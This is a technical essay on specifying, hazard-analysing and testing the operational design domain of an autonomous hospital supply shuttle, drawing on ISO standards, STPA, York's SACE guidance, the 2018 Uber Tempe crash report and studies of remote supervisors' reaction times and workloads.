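### Conditions that combine badly

A table that lists each limit separately permits every combination of the values in it, and some combinations may be dangerous. Suppose the shuttle's cameras detect a person in dark clothes from 30 m away by day and from 8 m at night. Suppose also that the shuttle begins to brake half a second after detecting a person, and slows at 4 m/s² on dry ground but only 2.5 m/s² on wet ground. From 20 km/h it stops in about 6.6 m on dry ground and 9.0 m on wet ground, so it can stop in time on wet ground by day or on dry ground at night, but not on wet ground at night.

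At 20 km/h on a wet day, the shuttle has 30 m to stop and needs 9.0 m. On a dry night it has 8 m and needs 6.6 m. On a wet night it has 8 m and needs 9.0 m, so it hits the person. Wet ground, darkness and 20 km/h are each acceptable in the table, and any two of them are acceptable together, but all three together are not.

The developers could exclude wet nights from the ODD, which would leave the hospital without a shuttle on those nights, or they could keep wet nights and lower the top speed to 15 km/h, at which the shuttle stops in 5.6 m. The second option adds two minutes to the run but seems better. ISO gives a similar example, in which a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

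Checklists are poorly suited to recording conditions that depend on each other. Khastgir points out that a table has no natural place for a rule such as "motorways, but only when it is not raining", and recommends writing such rules as sentences. Sentences can be ambiguous, which is one reason engineers have turned to formal languages. Deciding which combinations of conditions need a rule requires hazard analysis.

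### Rules that a computer can check

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, sets out the underlying logic. Take every attribute that matters, such as road surface, light and speed, and list the values it can have. The operational domain is the set of all possible combinations of those values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

where each D is the set of values for one attribute. An ODD specification is a finite list of statements about the attributes, which the developers join with "and" and "not". The ODD itself is the set of combinations that make the whole specification true:

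ODD = {x in OD : Spec(x) is true}

With separate limits, the ODD is a rectangular box inside this space. A dependency cuts off a corner of the box. For the shuttle, the rule is:

not (surface = wet and light < 50 lux and speed > 15 km/h)

Shakeri leaves conditional statements to later work, but a simple one like this can already be written with "and" and "not". Rules about time, such as a limit on how long heavy rain may last, need more than these two operators.

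This treatment makes monitoring easy to define. The vehicle measures the current conditions and evaluates the specification with those values, which gives true or false. The result can be wrong if the measurements are inaccurate, and Shakeri does not settle how to handle measurement error.

Developers can easily forget to decide whether a condition that the specification does not mention, such as fog, is inside the ODD. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, fog is allowed because an unmentioned attribute may take any value. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) takes the restrictive approach, in which only the conditions that the developers list are inside. If the specification does not mention fog and a shuttle hits a bollard in it, the failure is inside the ODD only under the permissive rule. The frozen text should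 state which rule applies.

Skoglund and colleagues turned ISO's attributes into templates in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for software settings. A template can set permitted ranges and require a value, such as whether traffic drives on the left or the right. When they entered a speed limit of 31 under a global maximum of 30, Pkl rejected the file and identified the line at fault. They also describe a dependency in which lanes must be wider than 2.6 m if trucks are present, but the template they print omits it and limits lane width to between 2.7 and 3.2 m with or without trucks. Pkl has no built-in version history, so a team that wants to freeze a specification needs a separate tool to track versions. Skoglund and colleagues have not yet developed checks that run during driving.

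*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) comes closer to scoring actual runs. It presents a tool that translates an ODD into logic and passes it to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. In the paper's example, a parking system may operate on snow and on the road's shoulder, but not on a snowy shoulder. Given a snowy shoulder as the current situation, the solver reported a contradiction, which means the situation was outside the ODD. The same check can show that an ODD contradicts itself and therefore permits nothing. In tests against an ODD with 1,000 variables, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, up to 5,000, which is about as many as 13 shuttle runs would produce at one reading per second.

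Companies can now exchange such files in a common format, OpenODD. ASAM (2025), a standards association whose members include carmakers and their suppliers, released version 1.0.0 in April 2025. The format works with spreadsheets as well as code, and it can describe the conditions at a deployment site as well as an ODD. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, an engineer from Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles described using it in the company's driverless vehicle programme. Developers cannot use any of these tools to determine whether 15 km/h is slow enough.

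### The campus as it really is

The ODD describes the conditions the developers designed the shuttle for, and the target operating domain describes the actual conditions on the campus. HORIBA MIRA gives the example of roundabouts. Suppose a vehicle's ODD covers roundabouts with a radius of 4 to 25 m, and the planned route seems to have only roundabouts between 4 and 15 m. A survey then finds one of 3.8 m. That roundabout is part of the target domain even though it falls outside the ODD, so the developers must extend the ODD or change the route. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain, so it calls for an objective ODD boundary and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it.

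HORIBA MIRA wants developers to tie the target domain to a named place and do much of their testing there. A slight difference in line markings, or a metal object that reflects radar, could change how a vehicle behaves even if a person would see nothing odd about the street. Some of the people it consulted objected because they hoped to get approval once and deploy anywhere. HORIBA MIRA replied that this was a reasonable long-term ambition but unrealistic in 2022. It compared the vehicles to train drivers, who must qualify for a particular route as well as a particular train.

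The shuttle has only one route, so its developers lose little by accepting this and have much less to test. HORIBA MIRA calculates that 20 parameters, each divided into ten bands, give 10²⁰ combinations. A single route fixes lane width, gradient, bend radius and many other parameters. If it fixed 12 of the 20, 10⁸ combinations would remain, still too many to drive but far easier to sample.

The same arithmetic gives developers a reason to keep narrowing the domain. They might add dry ground, full daylight, light wind, few pedestrians, no parked vans and a strong radio signal. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold at once only 26% of the time. Even with an excellent safety case, the shuttle would sit in its bay for about three hours out of four. Porters would carry the supplies during those hours, and eventually staff on a ward short of dressings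 would press someone to send the shuttle outside its permitted conditions. HORIBA MIRA warns that a company could finish testing for a very tight ODD and find no commercially viable place that fits it.

A usefulness target in the pass criteria would guard against this. For instance, the hospital could require that at least 90% of scheduled deliveries start and finish inside the ODD in an ordinary month. To check that this target is realistic, the developers would have to record rain, light and foot traffic on the campus before freezing anything.

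### At the edge

A vehicle can avoid crossing some boundaries through route planning. Waymo's software, as HORIBA MIRA describes it, will not plan a route outside its mapped area. But weather can change around a vehicle and put it outside its ODD. ISO wants the system to compare current conditions with the ODD and predict an exit early enough to stop safely, ask a person to take over or continue in a reduced mode. Its standard does not cover monitoring requirements, however, so developers have to decide themselves how much time is enough.

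The rule might require the shuttle to begin its fallback within 30 seconds of the rain passing the limit, slow to 10 km/h, and reach a named stopping place within two minutes in total. At that speed, the shuttle can travel 250 m in the remaining 90 seconds, so the stopping places can be no more than 250 m apart. If the campus has room for only four, the developers need a different rule. The shuttle may set off again when the rain has stayed below 2.0 mm/h for ten minutes and the supervisor releases it. The gap between 2.0 and 2.5 mm/h keeps the shuttle from repeatedly stopping and starting when the rain hovers around the limit.

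Borderline runs need an assessor who does not work for the developers and who, ideally, classifies the weather from the independent instruments before learning how the run went. If the instruments can be wrong by 10%, a reading between 2.25 and 2.75 mm/h does not show which side of the limit the rain was on. A cautious rule counts failures in this range but not clean runs.

| What the instruments and the log show | Score |
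|---|---|
| Rain stays below 2.25 mm/h and the shuttle completes the run | Clean run |
| Rain stays below 2.25 mm/h and the shuttle stops because of rain | Needless exit; counts against the usefulness target |
| Rain peaks between 2.25 and 2.75 mm/h, or the instruments stop recording | Any failure counts; a clean run does not |
| Rain passes 2.75 mm/h and the shuttle completes its fallback in time | Correct exit; the testers keep a separate tally |
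| Rain passes 2.75 mm/h and the shuttle drives on and delivers safely | Failure |

The run in the last row counts as a failure because the safety case includes the claim that the shuttle detects when it is leaving its ODD, and on this run it did not. Developers may find this harsh, since nothing bad happened and the run was outside the ODD, but if such runs were excluded, the shuttle's record would look better the less rain its sensor detected. Suppose that in 700 runs the shuttle drives on through heavy rain 20 times without detecting it, and overshoots its stop in three of those 20. If the testers exclude all 20, they have 680 clean runs and an upper limit of 0.44%, which meets the hospital's requirement of 0.5%. If they count them, the shuttle has failed in 2.9% of its runs.

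ISO also wants tests that cross the boundary and tests that start outside it, where the shuttle should refuse to set off. During trials, it allows a safety operator or dispatcher to do the monitoring. This is sensible for safety, but if the supervisor calls the shuttle in whenever clouds gather, the testers learn very little about the shuttle's own monitoring. To show with 95% confidence that the shuttle misses no more than one exit in twenty, they need 59 exits in a row without a miss, and there may be none in a dry summer. They could set up sprinklers along part of the route and over the instruments. Feeding a false reading into the software would be cheaper, but it wouldn't test the rain sensor.

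## How does hazard analysis decide what to allow and forbid?

The 15 km/h limit for wet nights came from checking one combination of permitted conditions. Developers can't check every combination this way, so they use hazard analysis to find the dangerous ones. They usually use several methods, because starting from broken parts reveals different hazards than starting from a machine with no faults.

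### When a part fails

An analyst using failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) asks what would happen if each part of the system failed. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) set out the steps in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a report for the US road safety regulator. The analyst lists what each part does, how it could fail to do it, how severe the effects would be, and what could cause the failure. Once there is a detailed design, the analyst also estimates how likely each cause is and how likely the existing safeguards are to catch it. For the shuttle, the analyst might record that corrosion could make the brake valve stick shut, so that the shuttle does not slow down and runs into someone.

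Becker and colleagues applied the first four steps to a generic system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. They found 53 ways the system or the equipment connected to it could fail, and 211 faults that could cause those failures.

Some failures matter far more than others. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, engineers therefore rate each dangerous event. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) places this hazard analysis and risk assessment directly after the definition of the system. Engineers use three scales:

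- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
- exposure, from E0 to E4, for how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous;
- controllability, from C0 to C3, for how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm.

A grid converts the three ratings into a level from A to D, with D the strictest. If all three ratings are at least 1, the level depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

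Suppose the shuttle's brakes fail while someone is crossing in front of it. Many people on a hospital campus are frail, so S3 is reasonable. People cross the route all day (E4), and nobody is on board to steer away (C3). Together, these ratings give level D. If the developers fenced off most of the route, exposure might drop to E2 and the level to B.

Controllability is hard to rate when there is no driver. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 and assumed the worst class for the most highly automated vehicles. That assumption raised their rating for an unexpected loss of lane centring from ASIL B with an attentive driver at the wheel to ASIL D in a car that drives itself.

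The shuttle's developers can use these ratings to decide how well to protect the brakes against faults, but the ratings don't cover cases where the brakes, cameras and software all work and the shuttle still hits someone.

### When nothing fails

In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe how car ferries in Washington State once came to a standstill because nobody could drive the rental cars off them. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as parked cars do on a ferry. The device worked as intended, so a search for broken parts would probably not have revealed the problem.

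For road vehicles, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of hazard. It deals with "functional insufficiencies", meaning an inadequate specification, or sensors and software that do not perform well enough. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse and remote assistance, so the shuttle's supervisor falls within its scope. It excludes the electronic faults that engineers handle under ISO 26262.

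Engineers look for the conditions that expose an insufficiency. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) repeats an example from the standard's 2019 predecessor, that heavy woollen coats can affect ultrasonic sensors. A shuttle that relied on ultrasound could perform well all summer and then have trouble detecting visitors who wear such coats in January.

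Becker and colleagues applied the forerunner to a car that drives itself on highways with a driver ready to take over. They identified 59 possible triggers from limitations of the car's sensors and software and 22 from foreseeable misuse, and they proposed 126 countermeasures. Some of these narrow the ODD. For instance, the car would not operate on roads open to pedestrians and cyclists, or in reversible lanes without an adequate barrier against oncoming traffic. These restrictions could largely eliminate certain types of crash, but only if someone or something recognises when they apply. A driver may not know what counts as an adequate barrier, so the car has to check for itself.

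### Taking the shuttle through STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead of parts. Leveson and Thomas treat a system as a set of controllers, human or software, that give commands and receive feedback. Whether a command such as "brake" is safe depends on the circumstances, so the analyst looks for those in which giving it, or not giving it, leads to harm. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies the method outside transport, to a robot that assists with breast imaging.

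The analysis begins with losses, meaning anything that the people concerned would find unacceptable. The hospital might list three:

- L-1: injury to a person;
- L-2: delay to an emergency patient;
- L-3: supplies that do not reach the wards.

Next come the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Two of the shuttle's are:

- H-1: the shuttle is moving towards a person and cannot stop in time [L-1];
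- H-2: the shuttle is standing in the way of emergency traffic [L-2].

The brackets record which loss each hazard could cause. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about ten hazards. "Brake failure" does not belong on the list because it is a cause of H-1, and "the shuttle drives unsafely" does not belong because it does not specify what is unsafe. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the shuttle must be able to stop before it reaches a person.

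The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The shuttle's supervisor, at the top, can release a run or order a stop. Below the supervisor, the driving software controls the motor, steering and brakes. Cameras and wheel sensors send data to the software, and the supervisor sees video that may be up to 0.3 seconds old. Even before the detailed analysis, the diagram shows that neither the software nor the supervisor has any information about what is behind a parked van.

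After that, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the brakes, the results might include these:

| Unsafe control action (UCA) | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1: not given | The software does not brake when a person is standing in the shuttle's path | H-1 |
| UCA-2: given wrongly | The software brakes to a halt across the ambulance entrance when the way ahead is clear | H-2 |
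| UCA-3: given too early or too late | The software brakes too late after a person steps out between parked vans | H-1 |
| UCA-4: stopped too soon or held too long | The software releases the brakes while a slow walker is still crossing in front | H-1 |

Each entry has to include the circumstances, because braking to a halt is dangerous in UCA-2 but is what the shuttle should do in UCA-1.

### From parked vans to a test

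The last step of STPA is to work out how each unsafe control action could happen. For UCA-3, the software might give the command late, or the brakes might respond slowly to a prompt command. An FMEA would find a worn brake valve that slows the response. The more troublesome cause is that the software cannot detect a person behind a van until they step out, so the command comes late even though every part is working.

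*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) analyses almost the same hazard, a self-parking car hitting pedestrians hidden by objects. It traces the hazard through a tree of causes to conditions in the ODD. It also proposes using operating data to adjust the limits of those conditions automatically. That could improve the next version of an ODD, but during a confirmatory test it would change the limits before the testers had finished counting runs.

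To turn the finding into limits, suppose the person walks out at 1.5 m/s and the shuttle detects them as soon as they pass the side of the van. With the half-second delay and wet-ground braking assumed earlier, the shuttle takes 2.7 seconds to stop from 20 km/h, and the person walks 4.1 m in that time. From 10 km/h it takes 1.6 seconds, and the person walks 2.4 m. If the vans are at least 2.5 m from the shuttle's path and the shuttle passes them at no more than 10 km/h, it will stop before the person reaches its path.

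The developers could paint a line 2.5 m from the shuttle's path and add five entries to the specification and test plan:

| Part | Entry | Traced to |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | O-1: Vehicles in the van bay are parked behind the painted line | UCA-3 |
| Safety envelope | E-1: The shuttle drives at no more than 10 km/h beside the van bay | UCA-3 |
| Forbidden action | F-1: The shuttle must never drive past a vehicle that is over the line | O-1 |
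| Test scenario | T-1: On wet ground at night, a dummy emerges between two vans at 1.5 m/s, with the shuttle at various distances; the shuttle must stop before the dummy reaches its path | O-1, E-1 |
| Test scenario | T-2: The testers park a van over the line; the shuttle must stop short of it | F-1 |

Every entry traces back through UCA-3 to H-1 and L-1. The shuttle is not at fault when a badly parked van puts it outside its ODD, but it is at fault if it then drives past the van.

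Developers can also follow the links from an entry back to its hazard. If the hospital later asks for 15 km/h beside the bay, they can look up E-1 and find the hazard that led to it. They can then calculate that the vans would have to be 3.3 m away, and see that they would need to repeat T-1. An entry with no link to any hazard should be checked, because either it is unnecessary or someone knew about a hazard that the analysis left out.

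These limits do not protect everyone. A child running at 3 m/s would cover 4.8 m in the time the shuttle takes to stop from 10 km/h. The developers could put up a railing or ban vans from that part of the route. Otherwise, they have to record running children in the safety case as a remaining risk, and the hospital may well refuse to accept that risk.

### The order of work in York's guidance

In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) at the University of York divide safety assurance into eight stages. The first four start with a description of the setting and end with detailed requirements. They call their description of the operating conditions an operational domain model and treat ODD as the equivalent term for cars. Each stage produces documents for the safety case and a written argument that those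 documents are adequate.

| Stage | What the developers do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the system does by itself, where it does it, and which situations it will meet | Definition of autonomous capabilities; operational domain model and its validation report; operating scenarios and their validation report |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Analyse the decisions the system makes in those situations | Decision analysis report; list of hazardous scenarios; validation report |
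| 3. Safe operating concept | Decide how the whole system must behave to deal with the hazards | Safe operating concept; justification report |
| 4. Safety requirements | Divide the requirements among the parts of the design | Safety requirements for each level of the design; justification report |

In the second stage, the developers break each scenario into steps and find the points where the system must make a decision. At each point, they compare what is there with what the system detects, then go through its options. If the shuttle has not detected someone who has stepped out from between the vans, continuing at the same speed means a collision. If it detects a person who isn't there, it stops unnecessarily, which is dangerous in the ambulance entrance.

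The developers write each dangerous case in a standard form that gives the scenario, the state of the surroundings and the decision. For example, the shuttle is driving past the van bay, a person steps out between two vans, and the shuttle keeps its speed. Hawkins and colleagues leave the system's mistaken belief out of this description because it is only a possible cause. Leaving it out also makes the description easier to test, since observers can see a person and measure a speed but cannot see a belief.

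The safe operating concept comes closest to the text that the developers will freeze. It contains requirements for the system as a whole and a definition of "sufficiently safe", which has to come from legal, ethical and other judgements outside the guidance. It may also contain a reduced operating domain, which is a narrower set of conditions that applies, for example, after a fault. Hawkins and colleagues describe a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors and is then allowed only to drive slowly to a safe place. The supply shuttle could have a similar rule for when it loses the camera that faces the vans. The rule would work much like a minimum equipment list, except that the developers would have to justify it against particular hazards.

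The developers describe the setting first because they cannot look for hazards in an undefined place. They may then have to revise the description. In one example, a domain model for an office robot lists "doors" without specifying the material, although some sensors cannot detect translucent ones. In another, a model for a shuttle bus lists "people" without separating adults from children. The supply shuttle's ODD has the same weakness, as the calculation for a running child showed.

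Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the process with short examples and leave fuller ones to future case studies and experiments. So far, doing the steps in this order is mainly supported by reasoning.

### Hazards that nobody listed

No analysis lists every hazard, so the main objection to freezing the specification is that it may preserve whatever its writers forgot. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can write an exhaustive list of scenarios for a complex, open place such as a city street. The specialists whom Becker and colleagues interviewed for their 2020 report agreed that developers will probably never find every unknown scenario that a system cannot handle. In *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, ASAM says that ISO 21448 has the more modest aim of making it sufficiently unlikely that the vehicle will meet any of those that remain. Omissions can be fatal,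 as in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona after its developers had made no allowance for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing.

A better method can find more causes of hazards, but it may still miss some. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, so this claim needs independent support. A 2018 study by Becker and colleagues provides some. They applied both STPA and an older method, FMEA, to the same lane-centring system, and found 1,005 causal factors with STPA and 211 faults with FMEA. These totals are not directly comparable, however. The analysts applied 26 prompts to every component and connection, which can generate many similar entries, and 601 of the 1,005 causal factors were outside disturbances or interference from other parts of the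 vehicle.

The result also depends on who does the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) tested AI models from five vendors on STPA for hardware systems, and their thoroughness varied more than threefold. In a separate exercise, a model analysed the hazard analysis tool itself. All 156 unsafe control actions in that analysis had a link to a hazard and a constraint, but the tool created those links automatically. Complete links mean that the analyst has dealt with every hazard on the list, but developers cannot use them to find out whether the list is missing a hazard.

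The second half of the objection is weaker, because developers can still correct an omission after freezing the specification, as long as they do it in a new version. Suppose that on run 212 of the shuttle's trial, a van is parked behind the line, but its lowered tail lift (the folding platform at the back) sticks out over the line. A worker is standing on the platform, and the shuttle passes a few centimetres away without hurting anyone. F-1 forbids driving past a "vehicle" that is over the line, so the developers and the hospital could argue for weeks about whether a tail lift is part of a vehicle.

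The testers can act without settling the argument. They stop the trial, record the near miss as a finding against version 1.0, and send the specification back to hazard analysis. Leveson and Thomas expect later work to add to the list of hazards, and Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to return to hazard identification when a later stage reveals something new. In version 1.1, the 2.5 m distance could apply to every part of a vehicle and its load, and the test plan would include a lowered tail lift. The shuttle would start its runs again, as with any new version. The developers could not honestly use the 211 earlier runs to argue that even version 1.0 was acceptably safe, because they would know of a hazard that version 1.0 did not address.

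This procedure works only for hazards that turn up. If a worker stands on a lowered tail lift beside the route once in every 1,000 runs, a 300-run trial has only a 26% chance of including it. A rare hazard could therefore go unnoticed throughout the trial and into service, though leaving the specification unfrozen would not reveal it any sooner. It does help to look for unexpected hazards beforehand, for instance by driving the route for a few months without counting the runs, asking porters about near misses, and having someone independent review the hazard list. The specialists whom Becker and colleagues interviewed combined road tests with simulation, so that one odd event on the road could be simulated in many variations.

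The developers also need to agree beforehand that testers may stop the trial for a dangerous event that no rule covers. If the pass criteria mention only forbidden actions, speed and fallbacks, the testers could record run 212 as clean.

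## What does human factors review add to the specification?

Testers recorded the near miss on run 212 because they were there to see it. Once the shuttle is in service, the remote supervisor may be the only person who could notice one. "Watched by one remote supervisor" assumes that the supervisor is looking at the screen, will notice trouble in time, understands what the shuttle is doing, and can do something about it. Other parts of the specification depend on assumptions about how pedestrians, porters and van drivers behave. Human factors reviewers rewrite each of these assumptions as a condition that testers can check.

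### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had modified to drive itself hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was on its second lap of a test route, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

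Uber had restricted testing to mapped routes and a top speed of 45 mph, and had excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. The car was on a mapped route, on a dry, lit road, at just under 45 mph, so it was within all of these limits.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
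| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision that it can no longer steer around, and suppresses braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
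| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber's designers had not provided for jaywalking, even though operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers and Uber trained them to expect it.

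Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The suppression applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the suppression began. If the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits after that second, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

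The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, along with the pedestrian's drug impairment and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the video, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

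Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it usually works. According to the NTSB, people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. This is a problem for the shuttle because, if it meets the hospital's limit of one failed run in 200 and makes ten runs a day, its failures will be at least 20 days apart on average, and each supervisor will see them even less often. Airline pilots and people who supervise software agents also go through similar periods without having to correct anything.

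### Lines that would have exposed the assumptions

A frozen specification for Uber's test could have included these lines. The wording and figures are invented, but the last column comes from the NTSB's report.

| Assumption | Line in the specification | What Uber would have found |
|---|---|---|
| People cross at crosswalks | Pedestrians may cross anywhere on the route; in one test, a dummy pushes a bicycle across at night | The software had no provision for jaywalking |
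| The operator takes over during the suppression | The operator brakes within a stated time after an alert | No alert sounded when the suppression began |
| The operator is watching the road | Eyes off the road for no more than two seconds; managers review video from every shift | Managers rarely reviewed the video |
| One person can do the work of two | Two operators in each car; any change needs a new version | Uber had moved to one operator in autumn 2017 |

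These lines might not have saved the woman's life, because Uber already banned phones and still caught 18 operators breaking the rule between April 2017 and February 2018. But those cases showed that phone use was foreseeable misuse, which the developers should have planned for. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used two operators and a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It had removed the suppression and changed the software to allow for jaywalkers. It also tested at no more than 25 mph, which made the task easier for the operators and the software.

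### How long people take to respond

Takeover time is the time between a vehicle's request for help and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. One earlier analysis it cites covered 520 cases, with study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaging 2.72 seconds. Another covered 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with manufacturer means ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

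Averages understate the risk because some responses are much slower than the mean. Liang and colleagues warn that a time limit based on the mean would leave slower drivers too little time. Very long limits are also a problem because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. They therefore favour adjusting the limit to the driver and the situation, but say this needs more research. An adjustable limit would also be harder to freeze, because the developers would have to fix the rule for calculating it as well as its maximum.

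The experiments may also make people look more alert than they would be at work. In the simulator study in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request to take over came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took control. Participants were busy with a memory task but had not had time to become bored, whereas a night supervisor might wait weeks for a request.

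Remote supervisors have to work out what is happening from a screen. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024) reports that a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds. In a larger monitoring task at Coventry University, people took an average of 13 seconds to respond, during which the shuttle would travel 72 m at 20 km/h.

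The shuttle therefore has to stop by itself when a person steps out from between two vans, and the developers should not count on the supervisor anywhere in that part of the safety case. The supervisor can still help with slower problems, such as deciding what to do when a van blocks the route.

Delays in the radio link matter much less. Senator Edward Markey's staff asked seven companies about the people who assist their driverless vehicles remotely. The resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, gives average one-way delays from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and a worst case of 500 at one company, May Mobility. A delay of 500 milliseconds would put the shuttle outside its ODD, which requires less than 300, but it is still short compared with 13 seconds. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff intervene.

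### How many vehicles one person can watch

The 13-second average comes from an experiment in Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), in which 24 people watched three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. Participants only had to identify vehicles that needed help and pass them to somebody else. Their awareness of the situation was best with five vehicles, and they monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for help unnecessarily.

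Accounts of the nine-vehicle results conflict. The paper's abstract describes temporary surges to nine as manageable "without significant performance degradation". Coventry University's 2025 press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?*, reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. A hospital should not plan for one person to monitor nine vehicles on this evidence.

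Even the result for five vehicles applies to unusually busy conditions. Each vehicle had an incident designed to prompt a call for help about once every ten minutes, so someone watching five saw one about every two minutes. The shuttle's supervisor would watch a single vehicle that rarely needs help, which the study did not cover. Assigning one supervisor to each shuttle could lead to boredom or needless interventions, even though it seems cautious.

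The same experiment provides evidence on mode confusion, which occurs when a person thinks a machine is in one state and it is in another. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), each vehicle displayed a message explaining why it had stopped. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. Many of the vehicles that did not request help needed none, so the 94% figure is not a rate of missed failures. But supervisors who mostly follow the vehicle's messages may be poor at noticing failures the vehicle has not detected. Testers should therefore stage some failures in which the shuttle sends no message.

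Stops to pick up or drop off passengers accounted for 53.7% of the unnecessary interventions. Participants could not see how boarding was going, and one said they became convinced during a long stop that the vehicle had malfunctioned. The shuttle's supervisor could make the same mistake while ward staff unload it, so the screen should distinguish "unloading" from "stopped, reason unknown".

Commercial services assign far more vehicles to each remote worker because the workers do a different job. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 vehicles. The assistants respond to requests from the cars but do not watch the cars continuously.

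A ratio like this works only if the questions arrive at different times. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 of the dark signals, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in requests for confirmation delayed some answers and added to congestion. According to the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of a later city hearing, at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

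Rain could do the same to a hospital fleet. If one person supervised five shuttles, all five would stop when the rain passed the limit and wait for the supervisor to release them when it eased. If each release took two minutes of checking, the fifth shuttle would wait eight minutes for its turn. The developers would have to test this surge in the supervisor's workload as well as ordinary operation.

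### People who never agreed to take part

Human factors review should consider pedestrians, who don't have the training or job description that Uber's operators had. Where a woman was killed crossing the road in the Uber crash, the nearby median had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path, and signs telling people not to cross. After her death, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that were hard to walk on. Reviewers should therefore watch where people actually walk on the hospital campus, because a plan of the marked crossings would not show shortcuts across the grass.

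The earlier calculation for the van bay left the risk of a child running out, which is also realistic. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit a student, who had minor injuries, according to the NTSB. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* adds that the student had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead.

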